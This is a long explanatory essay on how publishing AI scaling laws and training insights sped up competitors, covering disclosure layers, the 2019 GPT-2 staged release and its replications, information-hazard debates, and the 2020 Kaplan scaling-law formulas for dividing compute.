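# Publishing AI Scaling Results and Training Insights: What Disclosure Changed and Why It Cannot Be Reversed

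## What a published scaling result tells competitors

The companies that build the largest language models, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, have often published research on how they train them. Competitors can learn from some of this research how to make progress, for example that models improve predictably as they get larger, or how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. A developer that makes such a finding can publish it, publish part of it or keep it secret. Publishing brings credit, attracts researchers and lets others check the result, but it also saves rivals the work of discovering it themselves. Developers have faced this choice repeatedly since 2019. AI policy researchers disagree about how much the published findings sped up competitors and whether the effect was good or bad.

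### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model's size is the number of parameters it has, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The model reads text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. Researchers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted about 16 billion words of web text into about 23 billion tokens.

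Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. Two of these are used to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much.

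Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the one that did. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and complete certainty gives zero. Researchers average this number over text that the model did not see in training.

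A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they raised any one of these quantities, so long as the other two did not limit performance. The relationship was a power law, so each doubling of a quantity cut the loss by a fixed proportion, which was about 5% for the number of parameters. Before paying for a large model, a team can train a series of small, cheap ones and use the fitted curve to estimate roughly the loss of a model that costs a thousand times more.

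A published scaling law gives competitors limited guidance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a scaling law with a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings. Even a very large increase in compute may reduce the loss only slightly. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but the formula does not predict which new tasks a model will be able to do.

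### Four layers of disclosure

A publication can give away several things at once, and a competitor gains something different from each.

The most limited disclosure is an existence proof, a public result showing that something works but not how to do it. Bostrom (2011) gives the example of the atomic bomb in *Information Hazards*. The idea that fission can make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works makes imitation even more likely. In AI research, a rival learns from an existence proof that an expensive project can work.

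A competitor that knows a large model works still does not know whether a larger one would be worth its cost. To judge that, it needs to know how much the loss falls as compute increases, which a scaling law describes. The curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. An executive with this figure must still judge what that reduction is worth, but has much less reason to doubt that it will come.

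The recipe consists of the method details that another team needs to reproduce a result. It typically includes hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training, such as how far the parameters move at each step. Finding good values takes many trial runs. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that disclosing all the hyperparameters of a model similar to GPT-3 saves an imitator about 8 percent of the total compute cost, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 20 percent. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, took its settings from OpenAI's paper instead of searching for its own.

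Artefacts are the usable products of research: model weights (the trained values of the parameters), code and datasets. In May 2022 Meta released the weights of OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, to researchers whose applications it approved. A person with the weights can run the model or train it further for a specific purpose without paying for Meta's final training run. Cottier estimated that the compute for that final run cost $1.7 million.

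Developers rarely treat all four layers alike. All of the developers in the Rethink Priorities case studies published their model designs, training details and hyperparameters, but they released code, datasets and weights much less often. A disclosure's value also depends on who reads it. Cottier judged that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind (then a separate laboratory under the same parent company) already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model, but had not realized how useful it would be or how predictable the gains from scale were. For them, the existence proof and the return to compute were the valuable parts. Smaller groups had more use for the other layers. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

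Cottier's study is the fullest evidence on this question, but it is not strong evidence. It covers nine models of one kind, and he warned that many of his main conclusions depend more on argument and intuition than on hard data.

### Measuring acceleration

Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner a competitor reached a result than it would have without a disclosure. If a laboratory matched a published model in January 2021 and would otherwise have done so in July 2021, the acceleration is six months. The figure varies by competitor and by result, so the same paper may speed up one laboratory by a year and another not at all.

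Nobody can observe what would have happened if the result had not been published. Researchers have three ways of estimating it, and each tends to be biased in a different direction.

One way to estimate how much a disclosure accelerated competitors is to extrapolate earlier trends. The researcher plots, for example, the training compute of past models against their dates, then extends the line to see when it would have reached the level of the disclosed model. The result depends heavily on which models are plotted. A line through average models lags behind what the richest laboratories could have done, so it makes the acceleration look too large. The method also misses competitors' private work. A laboratory that was three months from the same result does not appear in the trend until it publishes. The earlier trend already includes any acceleration that previous disclosures caused, which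 makes the estimate too low, but this error is smaller.

Another method is to ask people who were there. Cottier interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Testimony can reveal private work that no trend would show. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave the example of chain of thought, the intermediate working that a model writes before its answer. He says that people at OpenAI had discussed the technique before they trained GPT-3, and that outsiders discovered it independently several times within two months of the model's release. If that is right, a paper announcing the technique would have accelerated others very little.

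But memory is unreliable here. A successful idea seems obvious in hindsight, so a witness may sincerely believe that the laboratory was about to try it anyway, and underestimate the acceleration. The people who made a discovery also gain from calling it decisive, while their rivals gain from saying that they were nearly there. Confidentiality agreements keep many of the best-informed witnesses silent.

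The third method is to measure how long replication took. Anyone can look up the dates, but the result depends on which ones are used. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Rethink Priorities counted seven months until a competitor had a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, and 23 months until Meta published the first successful deliberate replication. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021, so using publication dates would have made the first gap 19 months.

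A more serious problem is that replication lag doesn't show how much a disclosure accelerated a competitor. The lag is the time from the disclosure to the competitor's success, whereas acceleration is how much sooner the competitor succeeded than it would have without the disclosure. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result in January 2020 and a rival matches it in January 2021, a lag of twelve months. If the rival was already working on the same idea and would have finished in March 2021, the paper saved it two months. If it had no such plans and would have succeeded only in 2024, the paper saved it three years.

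The time a rival takes to replicate a result therefore does not by itself show how much the paper helped. A quick rival may have nearly finished the work before the paper appeared. A slow one may have learned from the paper on the first day that the project was worthwhile, then spent two years finding the money and the engineers. Cottier thought that compute and then expertise were the main obstacles for developers who tried to build models like GPT-3, and a long lag mostly measures obstacles of that kind. The lag is more informative when a researcher compares it with the time the project takes from start to finish. A rival that matches a result in two months, when the work takes six, must have started before the disclosure.

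The estimate also depends on how much of the finding was already public, since the more that was known, the sooner someone else would probably have completed it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces partial descriptions of such laws to Cortes and colleagues in 1993 and Hestness and colleagues in 2017, before the OpenAI paper of 2020. The idea therefore probably would not have stayed undiscovered for long, but the earlier work does not show that any competitor would have acted on it at the same time.

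### Information hazards and the dispute over publication

The danger in such disclosures is usually called an information hazard, which Bostrom defined as the risk that true information will, if it spreads, do harm or help someone else do it. His categories fit the layers of disclosure fairly well. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and includes detailed recipes and model weights. An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details, such as an existence proof. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea that is already public. This last hazard is easy to underrate, but a finding can do further harm after publication simply because people talk about it more. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and free software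 tools.

A finding can be an information hazard even if its discoverer was right to publish it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can cause harm but expressly did not weigh those harms against its benefits, and people disagree about how the two compare.

Critics of publication mainly argue that it could bring new capabilities sooner and leave researchers and governments less time to prepare. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems reliably safe. Publication may also intensify competition, because when more developers are close to the lead, each has more reason to hurry and less reason to spend time and money on precautions. The leader can also use what its rivals publish to reach the next stage sooner than it would have alone. Cottier expected the top developers to become more secretive and thought this would be beneficial overall. Bostrom described a similar problem in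 military research. If a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation, inventing faster doesn't lengthen its lead and only brings both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

Defenders of publication answer that secrecy also leaves the public unprepared. A published scaling law lets a government or an independent forecaster estimate what next year's budgets will buy, using the same curve a competitor would use. Published methods and weights spread access beyond a few rich companies and let outsiders look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Even Cottier, who wanted less diffusion, favoured supporting outside scrutiny of the leading developers and some safety research elsewhere.

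In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano makes a more direct case for openness. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI development. He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to visible capabilities. People who work with the models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so the information is most useful to those outside the field. His argument covers test results, descriptions of what models can and cannot do, and small design details that are hard to separate from them. It does not cover full training recipes, so a person could accept all of it and still want recipes kept secret.

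Part of the disagreement is about whether time lost now can be recovered later. Christiano thought that earlier investment uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later, so speeding up progress by a day now might slow it by about half a day in the future. He also thought that a day of preparation is worth perhaps twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangers directly and governments take them more seriously. If both guesses are right, a modest acceleration now causes almost no net loss of useful preparation. But Christiano accepted that the later slowdown could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 of a day, and near the bottom of that range the critics' concern about lost time mostly holds.

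## GPT-2, 2019: the model withheld, the method published

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on a new language model, GPT-2, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and abusive posts. Over the next nine months it studied these risks and released the other versions from smallest to largest, which it called staged release. Its researchers had already explained in the paper how they built GPT-2, so OpenAI delayed the finished model but not the method.

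### OpenAI's early statements on openness

When OpenAI began in 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said in an interview that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. But in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, the company wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, reports that no other prominent laboratory was making this argument in public at the time.

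OpenAI's Charter contained no rule for deciding which findings to withhold. Also in 2018, some OpenAI staff had helped academics at Oxford and Cambridge write a report on malicious uses of AI. The report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their results, but warned that this would be hard because other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

With GPT-2, the staff had to decide whether to release the model. They spent much of 2018 trying it out, and some wondered whether they had built the written equivalent of deepfakes. A senior employee told Shevlane that he had alarmed his colleagues by posting false news stories he had generated about Theresa May and Brexit. The staff also wanted the field to practise holding work back before anyone built something much more dangerous.

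OpenAI staff were also watching Google. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related model design, Transformer-XL, and listed writing long, realistic articles among its possible uses. The same employee recalled concluding that Google was working on the same thing and would release it in the usual way, so OpenAI should speak first. If he was right about Google, the GPT-2 paper can't have saved it much time. But he was describing a rival's plans from the outside and had his own decision to justify.

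### What OpenAI released and withheld

GPT-2 is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its transformer design came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and the training method was also familiar. OpenAI's main change was scale. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, against 117 million in the original GPT of 2018, and OpenAI trained it on more text with more compute. It could continue a few opening lines with several paragraphs of coherent prose, better than any earlier model could, though users often needed several attempts to get a good result.

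On 14 February OpenAI released the paper, a blog post, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions. It later released the larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and the code for generating text |
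| May | 355 million | Sample outputs of all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and its risks |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its policy again in six months, so outsiders did not know whether they would ever get the largest version. OpenAI did not mention a staged release until May. It never released the full dataset or the training code, as Aaron Gokaslan, who replicated the model as a student, pointed out in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

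The paper therefore showed competitors on the first day that such a model could be built, and much of how to build it. It also compared four sizes of model, so readers could see that the larger ones performed better. Connor Leahy, another student who set out to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released contained the model's structure and was about 80 percent of what he needed. A laboratory with engineers and computers could start work at once, so the people who had to wait were mostly those who could not train a large model themselves.

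### What nine months of study found

OpenAI planned to learn from each version before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what it learned. The company gave four outside groups early access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied its biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on ways to detect its writing.

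The standard contract required each partner to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to submit any manuscript to it 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had results to report only from Cornell and Middlebury.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had it write the rest. For each of the three larger versions, they generated 20 continuations, picked the three or four most readable, and asked people whether they found them credible. About 66 percent of the ratings for the 355-million-parameter version were favourable. For the two largest versions, around 75 percent were, statistically similar to the rating for the real newspaper.

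Someone running a large disinformation campaign would not have time to choose the best stories by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a program screened out the obvious failures. This time they scored each text out of ten for credibility, combining readers' views of its clarity, accuracy and believability. When OpenAI announced the final release, it reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

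OpenAI said that the small gain from the last step, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the largest version. That is a reasonable argument for the November decision, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But the step up to that version had added 0.65 points, more than three times as much. So in August, before it had the results of the second study, OpenAI had already released a version that was, by this measure, nearly as convincing to readers as the largest one.

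The Middlebury researchers showed that an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to its own purposes. They fine-tuned four versions, training each a little further on a small set of white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist texts, and found that each could produce propaganda consistent with its ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. An analyst who saw it flag even one or two percent of an account's posts would therefore have good reason to be suspicious.

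OpenAI also built detectors to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. A simple one, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In November, OpenAI released a stronger detector, which it had built by training Facebook's language model RoBERTa on the same task. This detector was right about 95 percent of the time for the largest version.

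OpenAI did not think this accurate enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, that one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written and that the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time on both kinds of text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false positives. Attackers could make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their earlier detectors fell to 76 percent.

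To find out whether anyone was misusing GPT-2, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. It found people talking about using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted most of the discussion.

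This method could only find people who discussed their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into unskilled users, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded professionals such as state agencies. They thought the professionals were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI did not have the resources to track them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but not what they had done with them.

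### Who copied GPT-2

While OpenAI was studying its model, others were training similar ones. Based on the accounts Shevlane collected, at least six groups had done so by the end of August: a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face, researchers from Facebook and Harvard, Leahy, two students at Brown University, and the chip company Nvidia. They made different choices about what to release.

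The Washington and Allen Institute team published its model, Grover, in late May after about two months' work. The team had trained Grover specifically to write fake news, in order to study the threat and build a detector. Readers rated its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team released the training code and the smaller models at once, and sent the largest model to researchers who requested it by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

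In June, Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had worked on it for about 200 hours and had never used a transformer before the project. Google had given him free computing time, which he valued at about $43,000. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy accepted the concern but still leaned towards releasing it.

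A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then tried a different argument. He told Leahy that he did not expect the model to do much harm. He was worried about later and far more powerful systems, whose developers would need to feel free to take their time, and he thought that respecting OpenAI's caution now would help establish that norm. This immediately convinced Leahy, whom OpenAI's warnings about misuse had not persuaded, and he kept his model private. He withheld little by doing so, because the model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

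The two students at Brown, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did release their model, on 22 August. *OpenGPT-2* emphasizes that they were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They started from Grover's public code, changed it to match GPT-2's training task, and kept most of Grover's settings. Building the dataset took more guesswork, since OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its text. They collected the pages linked in popular Reddit posts, then removed duplicates and very short documents. They wrote to OpenAI's researchers for clarification but got no answer.

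Their model predicted text slightly less well than the largest GPT-2 on most tests, but better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released. Gokaslan and colleagues put the price of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, a figure that covers one training run. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google on ten models, of which the first was the best. He also thought a patient team could have done the job for less than $10,000.

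The pair gave two reasons for releasing the weights. OpenAI's policy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had shown that it was not. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI had kept its own dataset private, which gave others a reason to make a public one. The pair's replacement, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. Users downloaded it from Hugging Face about 1.2 million times in February 2023, according to Brown University.

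Commercial interests made the copying easier. Google and Nvidia sell competing hardware for training AI models, and each wanted to show that its own worked well for models of this size. Google supplied computing to the Grover team, Leahy and the Brown students. In August Nvidia announced Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. It published a paper and the code for splitting the training across many of its chips, but not the weights. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Nvidia's code was probably more useful to a competitor trying to go beyond GPT-2 than the weights OpenAI withheld.

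In September, the software company Salesforce released the weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and the Grover team made its largest model public. Shevlane estimated that OpenAI's policy had kept a model comparable to the largest GPT-2 out of the reach of malicious users for about four to seven months, and called the policy a partial success. A senior OpenAI employee told him that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last version in November. OpenAI said publicly that it released the model to complete the planned process as a test case for other developers.

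Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, and motivated people could replicate the results anyway. By publishing the paper, OpenAI had therefore limited how long it could withhold the weights.

### What the experiment could test

OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment. It was at best a weak test of whether people would misuse the weights, because nobody had released a comparable model in February to show what would happen without a delay. OpenAI had found little misuse by November. Perhaps the delay had worked, or few attackers were interested, or those who were interested had escaped notice. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be useful. Solaiman and colleagues gave some support to this last explanation, noting that it was still difficult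 to make a language model write convincing messages consistently without a lot of human supervision.

The replications provided a rough substitute for a control. Anyone could download the Brown students' model from late August and Salesforce's from September, and OpenAI saw no serious move towards misuse before it released the full GPT-2 in November. This suggests that an earlier release would not have set off an immediate wave of abuse by amateurs. But two or three months is a short time, and OpenAI was still relying on the same public forums, where it could not see what professional groups were doing. The delay was also least likely to stop these groups, because a government agency could easily afford $50,000 for its own model.

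OpenAI also did not say in advance what level of misuse, credibility or detection accuracy would have led it to keep the largest version private. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of releases, but they set no threshold, so it is hard to know how much the studies influenced the schedule.

The experiment did not test whether the paper accelerated competitors. OpenAI published the paper in full on the first day, so rivals had the method at every stage of the release, and there was no period without it for comparison. OpenAI also knew little about what its rivals were doing. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement they had been unsure whether other laboratories would build similar systems, or how quickly, and that afterwards they were largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

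OpenAI's publication clearly prompted the work of the people who copied GPT-2, though none of them was competing with OpenAI for the lead in AI. The Grover team started in April, two months after the announcement, so it had not already been close to finishing. The Brown students set out specifically to reproduce GPT-2. Leahy was also motivated by the secrecy. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that copying something frightening and forbidden was much more exciting than copying an ordinary model.

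The evidence that the GPT-2 paper sped up other developers is much weaker for companies that already had their own reasons to train large language models. Google had published one, BERT, in 2018, and also had Transformer-XL. Nvidia had a commercial reason to train very large models regardless of what OpenAI did. Nobody has shown when either company would have built a model of GPT-2's size without the paper. The six months between GPT-2 and the Brown students' copy do not help answer this, because they depended on how soon two students became interested and found free computing power.

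### The dispute over the release

Many AI researchers objected to the policy from the start, and some accused OpenAI of hype. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also claiming that the model is unusually powerful, and OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists before most scientists could examine it. The company was also raising money in 2019 as it moved away from its non-profit structure, and Microsoft became an investor that year. Critics pointed out that GPT-2's methods were mainstream and that its score on a standard test of language modelling was only a little better than the previous best.

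Shevlane had some sympathy for OpenAI on this point. AI usually advances in small steps, so critics can describe almost any new model as a minor improvement, and researchers compete hard for credit. A laboratory that warns of a new capability will therefore look boastful, even when the warning is sincere. This makes OpenAI's motives hard to judge from the announcement alone. The interviews suggest that its staff were worried but also wanted the decision to attract attention.

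The complaint that OpenAI was obstructing research has firmer evidence. Only four partner groups had access to the larger versions before their public release. Zellers said OpenAI had offered his team only a restricted demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, with no access to the weights and no way to change how text was sampled from it. His team decided it could not do useful work on those terms and built Grover instead. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 itself. OpenAI restricted access to slow the spread of such models, but in these two cases the restriction led other people to build one. Shevlane concluded that a better way of giving researchers access would have strengthened the policy.

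Other critics thought the delay was pointless because replication would be easy. One professor told the press that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. A close copy took six months to appear, so the policy did gain some time. The critics were nearly right about the difficulty, though, since two beginners made the copy as soon as they had the computers.

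OpenAI's defenders saw the episode mainly as a rehearsal. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while this still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready when the habits mattered. On this view, the policy could succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless, as long as other developers learned to consider the risks before releasing a model and respected another laboratory's decision to wait.

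Several other developers also delayed or withheld their models. Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI had. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news. The Facebook and Harvard researchers kept their 1.4-billion-parameter model private. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter language model.

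OpenAI's staff took some credit for Google and Microsoft withholding model weights, saying that they had made companies more afraid of bad publicity. They may well be right, but Shevlane could not interview the people who made those decisions, and large companies have commercial reasons for keeping expensive models to themselves. The precedent was also limited to weights, and Nvidia, Google and Facebook kept publishing papers about their methods. Withholding only the weights may slow down someone who wants to misuse a finished model, but it offers little protection against a competitor who wants to build a better one.

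### What attackers already know and what defenders can do

Much of this argument used ideas from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker and then publish the details. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that people in AI had adopted that field's conclusions without checking whether they applied to AI. In their view, the effect of a disclosure on misuse depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders, which varies from case to case.

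They first asked what attackers would have known without the publication. Publishing adds little to the danger if attackers already have the knowledge, can work it out themselves or can get it from one another, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. For defenders, the questions are whether the publication teaches them something new, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it would cost to deploy it everywhere.

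This analysis favors disclosing software flaws, because programmers can often write a correction within weeks and send it automatically to every computer that needs it. Machine-written text and speech are harder to defend against because they exploit ordinary human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which a software update cannot correct.

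Zellers and others replied that the models themselves were the defence, because they were good at detecting their own writing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this claim was too strong. When the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the team retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector can likewise discard everything it would flag. OpenAI accepted this risk when it made its own detector public. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant share of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

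Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that a disclosure's value depends on who reads it. The readers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves, a range they called the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight can therefore help even strong research groups that had narrowly missed it, whereas code and weights mainly help weaker or poorer ones.

OpenAI delayed releasing the weights, which would have helped spammers and amateur propagandists, but published the insight, which was more useful to well-funded laboratories and governments. This policy makes sense if the danger comes from amateurs, but much less sense if the danger is speeding up the most capable developers. Shevlane and Dafoe did not consider the second danger because they analyzed only deliberate misuse. They also left out the general benefits of open science, which they said might outweigh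 the harm even where publication helped attackers more than defenders.

Researchers often excuse publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe told them to ignore this and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is sensible advice for setting norms, because otherwise every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing at the others. But an estimate of how far a paper accelerated competitors depends on whether somebody else would soon have published the same thing.

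### Clark's reassessment in 2024

Jack Clark, who had telephoned Leahy on OpenAI's behalf, left the company, helped found Anthropic, another AI developer, and in 2024 published an essay on the GPT-2 decision. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage in which Clark compares forecasting the risks of AI with financial trading. A trader may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right, and Clark thought the same was true of predictions like those OpenAI made in 2019. Willison added that by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train.

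Clark also drew a lesson for policy, in a passage that *GPT2, Five Years On* (Burget, 2024) reproduces. He had come to prefer a small number of measures that would be useful however AI developed. He was wary of measures designed for one particular future, especially if their supporters were very confident about a danger that was still an unknown distance away. By that standard the nine-month delay was a poor choice, since it could prevent much harm only if people were about to start misusing models like GPT-2 on a large scale. The partner studies and detection work were better choices because they would be useful whenever the misuse came.

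## The 2020 scaling laws paper: returns to size made predictable

The four versions of GPT-2 were too few to show how well a model a hundred times larger would perform. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.), which OpenAI published in January 2020, eleven months after announcing GPT-2, gave formulas for estimating this. The paper consisted mostly of curves fitted to small training runs. It was probably more useful to a competitor deciding how much to spend on its next model than the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI had held back.

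### What OpenAI measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of the largest GPT-2. They used an extended version of GPT-2's dataset, or subsets of it as small as 22 million tokens. A typical run consisted of 250,000 parameter updates, and the model processed about half a million tokens before each one. A run of that length would have needed about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest model, less than half a percent of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

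The researchers also had to decide which parameters to count. A language model contains a table that converts each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and in a small model this table can hold most of the parameters. They excluded the table from the sizes in their formulas because models of almost every depth then fell on the same line, whereas deep and shallow models seemed to follow different curves when it was included.

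They fitted three formulas, each for a case in which only one quantity limits performance:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Tokens: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. C is the least compute that could reach that loss, measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). A practical run uses about twice as much. The large constants depend on how a program divides text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as N, D or C grows.

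| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The formulas matched the results over a hundred-millionfold range of compute and a millionfold range of model sizes, though the range of data was much narrower. The returns are small, since halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. But Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the largest sizes they tried, though they knew this must happen eventually because no model can predict text perfectly.

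### How to divide a larger budget

A laboratory with ten times more compute than before can train a larger model, train on more text, or do some of both. To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss at any point during training, assuming plentiful text:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are constants. The exponent for size differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate fit. The first term falls by only about 5 percent when the model doubles in size. The second falls by about 41 percent when the number of steps doubles, so it soon becomes small. After that, further training reduces the loss very little, and a larger model would make better use of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training should stop when the second term is about a tenth of the first, which leaves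 the loss about 10 percent above the level it would finally reach.

Researchers usually trained a model until its loss was within perhaps 2 percent of its final level. By the paper's estimate, a team could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping much earlier. A competitor could use this advice at once, even without a larger budget.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction here. Data has a larger exponent than model size, yet the rule puts most of the extra compute into size. This is because the data exponent describes a large model trained on too little text. When compute is scarce but text is plentiful, the model trains on each document only once and stops early, so the compute needed for extra steps matters more.

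The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73) and trained on about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27). These two factors multiply to ten because compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text. The loss falls by about 11 percent, since 10^-0.050 is about 0.89.

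With the paper's fitted constants, these ratios can be used to plan a training run. The first row below gives the best model for one petaflop-day of compute, calculated with the formula for C, and the later rows apply the rule.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens of text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 |
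| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 1.88 |

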